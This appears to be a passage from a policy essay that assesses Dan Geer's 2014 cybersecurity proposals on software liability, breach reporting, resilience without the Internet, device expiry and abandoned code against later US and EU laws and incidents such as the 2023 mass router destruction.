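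The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not include the choice at the centre of the Geer and Kamp draft. Its preamble exempts open-source software only when people develop or supply it outside commercial activity. A company that charges for a program remains liable even if it publishes all its source code. So does a company that supplies a program in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only for purposes such as improving security. A manufacturer that builds volunteers' code into its product is liable for their mistakes. The preamble treats "mere source code" as information and not a product, but that doesn't exempt a company selling the working program.

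The directive also covers a much narrower range of harm than clause 2. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. In the USB stick example, the stolen design documents belong to a business, and the thief copied them without destroying them. The leaked card number is a breach of privacy, which other laws cover. Joining a botnet may not damage the computer. None of Geer's three harms would by itself give the victim a claim, though someone could have one if the malware wiped their family photographs. The directive would not cover Delta's losses either.

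The EU uses a general test for defects and makes them somewhat easier for claimants to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective. Courts must presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence that it has to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is too technical for the claimant to prove a defect, showing that one is likely can be enough. The maker can rebut the presumption in any of these cases. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, which will probably be harder now that AI systems find hundreds of old flaws.

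The one concession to small software firms lets a manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree by contract not to recover its losses from them. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

Many of the mandatory rules will come from a second law, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. From 11 December 2027, makers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must fix flaws during a support period. Regulators can fine those who don't. The act also requires a list of software components, as clause 1 did, but makers don't have to give it to customers. Geer's draft had tried to avoid this kind of regulation in advance by letting makers build what they liked and pay for the results.

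The directive's preamble explains the revision by new technologies, circular-economy business models and global supply chains. Geer doesn't appear in it.

### Reporting, on the model of disease control

Liability only helps people who know they have been harmed. Geer cited Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which found, with support from a second index, that unrelated outsiders discover 70 to 80 percent of breaches. The victims might never learn of these breaches if the outsiders didn't tell them.

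The figure covers only breaches that somebody eventually found and investigators heard about, so it doesn't measure how many went undetected. It has also fallen somewhat. The incident response firm Mandiant reported that 57 percent of the organisations it studied in 2024 first learned of a break-in from an outside source, including ransom notes from the attackers.

Geer's model for breach reporting was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He attributed its success to mandatory reporting of certain diseases, the stored data and skill to tell an outbreak from a statistical blip, and teams it can send to take charge. Medical privacy is normally strict, but a patient with plague or anthrax loses it. Geer asked whether a break-in at a company, or even in a household, should be treated the same way, and whether failing to report one should be a crime. At the time, 46 states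 already had laws on reporting data breaches. These laws deal with the exposure of personal data and would not necessarily require a company to report an attack that shut down a power station.

Geer proposed that the law require firms to report breaches above some threshold of severity, which he said "we have yet to negotiate". Firms would voluntarily report near misses that fell below it.

Geer took the lower tier from *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a paper that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, had published two weeks earlier. Airlines must report accidents, but near misses are far more common, and airlines can often learn as much from them. Near misses are also ambiguous, and airlines fear that leaked data would damage their reputations and lead to lawsuits. So in 2007 the government contractor MITRE set up a voluntary system that collects the reports and sends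 back anonymised comparisons and safety advice. By 2014, 44 airlines were taking part.

Geer admitted that the medical comparison was imperfect. Professionals treat diseases, but amateurs deal with most malware. Malware is also global from the start instead of spreading locally first, and it is less predictable than disease because it comes from opponents who think. A ransomware gang showed such thinking in November 2023 when it complained to the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

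### The compulsory tier

Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the law to concerns after major attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. But no one has to report under the law until CISA issues a detailed rule, and negotiating Geer's threshold has been slow.

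CISA proposed a rule on incident reporting in April 2024. According to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, it would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley republished by Mondaq, relays the complaint that the rule's definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor events. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then a September 2026 target. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

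Other rules have moved faster:

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US infrastructure law (2022) | Operators in critical sectors | Reasonable belief in a serious incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a payment | Final rule pending in November 2026 |
| SEC rule (2023) | Public companies, to investors | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Took effect in December 2023 |
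| EU's NIS2 directive (2022) | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National laws due by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Makers of digital products | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 |

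NIS2 is closest to Geer's upper tier because it covers many kinds of serious failure and requires organizations to report them to public authorities. The SEC's rule serves investors, so it can leave out a dangerous attack that costs a large company little. Public disclosure may also give attackers information.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further than Geer asked by also making firms report vulnerabilities, though only those that attackers are already using. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the final deadline as 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, or one month for a severe incident. The duty covers products sold before the law, but *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says makers don't have to search their old products for problems.

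All four rules depend on what the firm knows or has decided. Geer pointed to this weakness with his 70 to 80 percent figure. A company that never notices an intruder has nothing to report, and a general duty on outsiders to tell the company would cover cases that these laws miss. Geer raised that possibility when he asked whether anyone who discovers an attack should have to report it, but he didn't say who his own rule would apply to.

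For a while the US also had something like the CDC's investigators. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on air accident investigation, in which officials and private experts studied major incidents together. The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were looking into Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

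### The missing near-miss system

The voluntary tier has fared worse. A US law of 2015 protects companies that share information about threats with the government and each other. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it in November, at first only until the end of January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that infrastructure operators wanted it extended for another ten years. The law makes it safer to pass on a warning, such as the address of a hostile server, but it did not create a body that gathers accounts of near misses and tells each firm how it compares with the rest.

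In the EU, both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act let firms report near misses voluntarily. Airlines that report near misses receive comparisons they could not produce alone, but neither the EU nor the US seems to offer a similar service to companies that report failed break-ins. Those companies mostly have to hope that their reports to a government office do some good. Danzig's proposal included money for a consortium to provide this service, and it would probably be cheaper to try than anything else in Geer's speech.

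## What should happen when systems fail or their makers walk away?

Liability and reporting could make failures rarer, but Geer assumed that serious ones would happen anyway. He meant several of his proposals to limit the damage when a vital system stops working or a company abandons a product that people still use.

### The argument from dependence

Geer called dependence the root cause of risk. If you can do without a system, its failure can't hurt you much. Risk is harder to judge when organisations share dependencies that none of them can see in full. A bank knows that it needs its power company, but may not know that the power company, the phone network and its own backup site all rely on the same software. Geer concluded that nobody can estimate how much society as a whole depends on the Internet, and that people therefore underestimate it.

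Geer argued that once people depend on a system, they secure it only for the short run. As failures become rarer, people take the longer quiet periods as proof of safety and depend on the system even more. The result is a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a flaw or dependency.

Suppose a payment system and its backup each fail on one day in 100 (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, both systems are down on one day in 10,000. If half of each system's failures come from a shared network, both are down on about one day in 200, fifty times as often.

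Geer's argument is weakest where it moves from "can't estimate" to "underestimate", because people sometimes exaggerate dangers they can't measure. Still, some later failures fit his account. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company few patients had heard of, stopped pharmacies and hospitals across the US from processing insurance claims.

*Recent Outages Have Economic Causes* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a week in November 2026 when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks, United Airlines and Apple all had outages. The incidents were unrelated, so the week as a whole was not a common-mode failure, but Schneier thinks centralisation and poor backups made such failures spread. Geer believed that people misjudge the risk, whereas Schneier thinks companies neglect backups because they bring in no money in the short run, while the public bears much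 of the cost of a failure. If he is right, showing companies their dependencies won't change much unless the law also makes them act.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators collect makers' lists of software components for selected types of product and work out which components the EU as a whole relies on. The law does not require them to do so.

Geer called the merging of the physical and digital worlds "convergence" and thought its defining feature was the giving up of alternatives. The custodian of his retirement savings, a federal accounts payable office and his employer's payroll service had all stopped accepting instructions on paper. He said each now depended on an Internet full of people who could intercept messages, and had doubtless lost the ability to return to a method that had worked for a century. The trend continued in 2025, when President Trump ordered the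 Treasury to stop issuing most paper cheques by the end of September.

### Running without the Internet

Geer argued that everything the government lists as critical infrastructure "must conclusively show how it can operate in the absence of the Internet". He compared this to the stress tests that regulators gave banks after the 2008 financial crisis. He also wanted organisations to keep serving people who refuse to use the Internet, because that keeps older and simpler methods in working order.

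The rule can't apply to every critical sector, because the US government counts communications as one and an Internet provider can't work without the Internet. Geer also didn't say how long an operator would have to run without the Internet or how much of its normal service it would have to provide, and the cost depends on both. A hospital that only has to treat emergencies using paper records for two days needs far less preparation than one that must run normally for a month.

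Two attacks show how a fallback can limit the damage when a system fails. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. In February 2022 an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which kept generating because they could run without it.

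A 2019 US law, whose sponsors cited the Ukrainian recovery, set up a pilot programme to study whether manual and analogue controls could protect the power grid, but it did not require utilities to install any. Most later measures have been advice. In 2022 CISA urged operators of industrial systems to test whether manual controls would keep critical functions running without a trustworthy network, and in 2025 it joined other agencies in telling them to practise manual operation. Neither the US nor the EU requires the general proof that Geer wanted.

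Banks face stricter requirements. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond if an attack got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems, and it required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. These exercises resemble the stress tests Geer had in mind, but a bank can pass them without showing that it could serve customers with the Internet down.

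Sweden has tried to do that for everyday shopping. Its central bank and the payments industry agreed that by July 2026 people should be able to buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card when the network is down.

### Devices that expire and devices that refuse

Geer thought that fallbacks were too complicated for a single policy, and used encryption to show why. When someone breaks an encryption algorithm, users need to switch to another. The replacement must already be in the software at both ends of the connection, along with a way for either end to force the change. To benefit from the switch, people must then turn off the broken algorithm, which they often fail to do. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could push many websites and browsers back to weak encryption from the 1990s that nobody had removed.

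Geer also considered encrypting everything twice, with two different algorithms, so that if one failed the other would still protect the data. Major browsers now do something similar when they set up a secure connection, combining an older method with one designed to withstand quantum computers.

If a device has no built-in spare, someone has to repair it later. That is easiest through a remote management interface, which lets people update or control the device from a distance. Many embedded systems (computers built into other devices, such as routers, meters and cars) lacked one, so someone would have to visit every device to fix a flaw. Geer said that some would be impossible to find, others impossible to reach again, and that there would be too many to visit anyway. But a device that does have a remote management interface attracts skilled attackers, who can capture it and use its management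 functions to stay in control and hide.

In *Trends in cyber security* (2013), a talk to the US agency that runs spy satellites, Geer asked whether to make embedded devices self-destruct at some age or to permit only those with remote management. In 2014 he accepted devices that nobody can update only if they are certain to stop working by a fixed date, and updatable devices only if they can reject a command.

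The expiry rule could cause the kind of common-mode failure it is meant to prevent, if every device of one model stops on the same day. An expiry date caused such a failure by accident in December 2018, when a certificate in Ericsson's network software expired and the British mobile operator O2, whose network served about 32 million people, lost its data service for most of a day. Makers could stagger the dates and give long warnings, but owners would still have to pay for replacements. Geer mentioned no exceptions, even for devices such as pacemakers and flood gates, where a scheduled stop could be dangerous.

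A device that can refuse commands has to tell good ones from bad ones. It usually does so by checking a digital signature, but an attacker who has stolen the maker's signing key will pass the check. If its checks are too strict, the device will reject repairs. The preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act says that consumer products should install security updates automatically but let users switch this off. Users who do so can leave their devices unprotected.

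Geer worried about governments as well as criminals. He asked how long it would be before a secret US surveillance court ordered a special update to gather evidence from one person's phone. In February 2016 an ordinary federal court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

### The router scenario

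Geer's main example was the home router. An engineer he knew had found that the code in cheap routers was four to five years old on average. Geer said an attacker could quietly take over a huge number of them, wait, and then make them all stop working and erase the software they needed to restart. Owners would have to throw them away, and the replacements would probably have the same flaws. He thought this could cut off a large fraction of Internet users.

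In November 2016 about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost service when attackers tried to add home routers to a botnet through a remote management port. The routers crashed, but most worked again after a restart and an update. The 2022 attack on Viasat did more lasting harm. The attackers got into the company's management network and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems, much as Geer had warned could happen if attackers captured management functions.

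The closest match to his scenario came between 25 and 27 October 2023. Black Lotus Labs (2024), the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, found that 49 percent of one US provider's modems disappeared from public scans in those three days. The affected routers would not restart, and customers needed new ones. Lumen did not name the provider, but according to CPO Magazine, Reuters journalists believed it was Windstream.

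Many reports put the loss at 600,000 routers, which is probably too high. According to Mobile Europe, that figure combined about 179,000 devices made by ActionTec with about 480,000 associated with Sagemcom. Lumen revised its account in June 2024 after hearing from a business partner. It now thinks the attack mainly hit ActionTec routers and that the provider may have taken the others offline itself to limit the damage. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs still writes of "hundreds of thousands" of routers, but the only specific count it gives for ActionTec is 179,000.

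Lumen was highly confident that the attack was deliberate, although it never recovered the program that did the damage. It suspected that the attackers got in through weak passwords or an exposed administration page. They used Chalubo, common malware that other groups were also using at the time. Lumen saw about 45 Chalubo control panels that autumn, only one of which was used in the destruction.

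Geer was therefore right that attackers could permanently disable routers in large numbers. So far he has been wrong about the scale, perhaps because most attackers have better uses for a working router. Krebs on Security (2025) described Aisuru, a botnet of about 300,000 hijacked devices that could flood a target with nearly 30 trillion bits per second and drew most of its power from customers of American Internet providers. Spies need working routers too. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, Chinese state hackers hid behind hundreds of small-office and home routers until a court-approved operation removed their malware in December 2023. Geer's scenario requires an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake, most plausibly a state at war.

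His complaint about old software still holds. In October 2026 the researcher Quentin Kaiser described a 16-year-old flaw in Wi-Fi code from the chipmaker Broadcom. Broadcom said it had known about the flaw since 2018 and had later replaced the code, but according to TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026), the fix never reached people's homes. Kaiser counted about 1.5 million vulnerable routers in Belgium alone, and TechSpot put the world total in the low hundreds of millions. An attacker has to be within radio range, so this flaw alone could not take down a country's routers. Kaiser found it in less than a week with the help of AI, and people using such tools will probably find many more flaws in devices that nobody updates.

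### Rules for unsupported devices

No major law makes a device switch itself off, as Geer proposed. Governments have instead told makers how long to support their products, or told owners when to replace them:

| Rule | Duty | Left to choice |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | Makers fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and show the end date at purchase | Owners may keep using the product afterwards |
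| UK product security rules (since April 2024) | Makers of connected consumer devices publish how long security updates will last | Makers choose the length |
| US directive BOD 26-02 (February 2026) | Federal civilian agencies replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks | Everyone else decides for themselves |

The EU rule's preamble calls for longer support than the table suggests for products that people normally use for more than five years, including routers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, partly to clarify how long support must last.

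The American directive comes closest to Geer's fixed date, although the agency has to remove the device. It covers equipment such as routers and firewalls, which CISA says state hackers exploit to get into networks, stay there and steal data. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list any devices they had that were on CISA's end-of-support list, and have a year to replace those whose support has already ended. Companies only get advice, and Vargas (2026), in *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers*, reported that agencies around the world were urging organisations to replace outdated equipment.

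Another American policy nearly conflicted with Geer's rule. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned the import and sale of new foreign-made consumer routers, with few exceptions, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The FCC (2026) later explained that its existing rules had the effect of prohibiting even security updates to models it had already approved. It waived the prohibition, at first until January 2027 and then until at least January 2029. If the waiver lapses while people still use those routers, the country will have many devices that nobody may patch and that never expire.

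### Abandoned code

Geer proposed that makers who abandon a program must publish its code, and he compared this rule to the way the law treats other property. Someone can eventually claim an abandoned car, the state takes over a forgotten bank account, and a landowner who tolerates a trespasser for long enough can lose the land. Microsoft had ended support for Windows XP four months before the speech, and Apple no longer updated older versions of its operating system, though many people still ran both. Geer thought somebody would be willing and able to write the missing patches once the code was public. Peters noted Geer's caveat that publishing the code was the worst option except for all the others.

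The comparisons with property are imperfect, because whoever claims an abandoned car becomes responsible for it, while nobody has to look after published code. It can also be hard to say when a maker has abandoned a program. Microsoft, for example, kept writing Windows XP patches for customers who paid, and in 2014 the British government bought a year of them for about £5.5 million.

In 2013, readers of the Linux news site LWN had already debated making XP open source in their comments on *Trends in cyber security*. One thought that attackers would have an easier job than the volunteers and would stay ahead of them, perhaps for the rest of XP's useful life. Another objected that as long as people kept using XP, its shortcomings held back everyone else on the web. A third wondered whether Geer meant the rule as a threat to make Microsoft resume its updates. The rule may work best as a threat,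 since a company with valuable code would rather keep patching it than give it away.

Publishing old code can also expose newer products that share it. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used a flaw present both in XP and in versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. If Microsoft had published XP's code in 2014, attackers could have studied it to find ways to break into the newer versions. However, keeping source code secret offers less protection now that AI tools can find flaws without it.

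The Linksys WRT54G router shows both the promise of the idea and a legal obstacle to it. Linksys built the router's software on Linux, whose licence required the company to share its changes, and published the code in 2003 after outsiders complained. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, which still provides updated software for many routers that their makers no longer support. But the Wi-Fi driver belonged to Broadcom and stayed closed. A maker can't publish code that it only licenses from someone else, so Geer's rule would leave some code unpublished unless it also bound suppliers. Volunteers also tend to work on popular products, and an obscure water meter might attract none.

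Geer offered a smaller case for anyone who found the rule too drastic. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the identity of websites, and anyone with its signing keys can impersonate those websites. If one goes bankrupt, he asked, "Who gets the keys?" He didn't answer, but it had already happened to the Dutch authority DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September 2011 after an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, which made its keys nearly worthless.

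No one should have taken over DigiNotar's keys, and publishing them would have been the worst outcome. Many embedded systems pose the same problem because they accept only updates signed with the maker's key. If the maker publishes the code but keeps the key, volunteers can't install their patches, but if it publishes the key too, attackers can install malware. A maker could avoid both problems by issuing one last update that lets owners approve new software themselves.

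No general law in the US or the EU forces makers to release abandoned code. The preamble of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act says they "should consider" releasing it when support ends, but this is not binding. They could publish the code or give it, under a confidentiality contract, to another company that promises to keep fixing flaws. Such a contract would address the worry about attackers reading the code and would oblige someone to maintain it. The act does require a maker that is closing down and can no longer comply with it to warn regulators beforehand and, as far as possible, its users.

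Video game players have since campaigned for something narrower. In 2024 Ubisoft shut down the servers of its racing game The Crew, which left buyers unable to play it, and the YouTuber Ross Scott started a campaign called Stop Killing Games. A related European petition collected nearly 1.3 million verified signatures, which obliged the European Commission to reply but not to propose a law. The campaign asks publishers to leave games playable when support ends. Publishers could often do this without releasing source code, for instance by letting players run their own servers. This would protect what people paid for, but it wouldn't make the games safer, because nobody would have to fix flaws found later.
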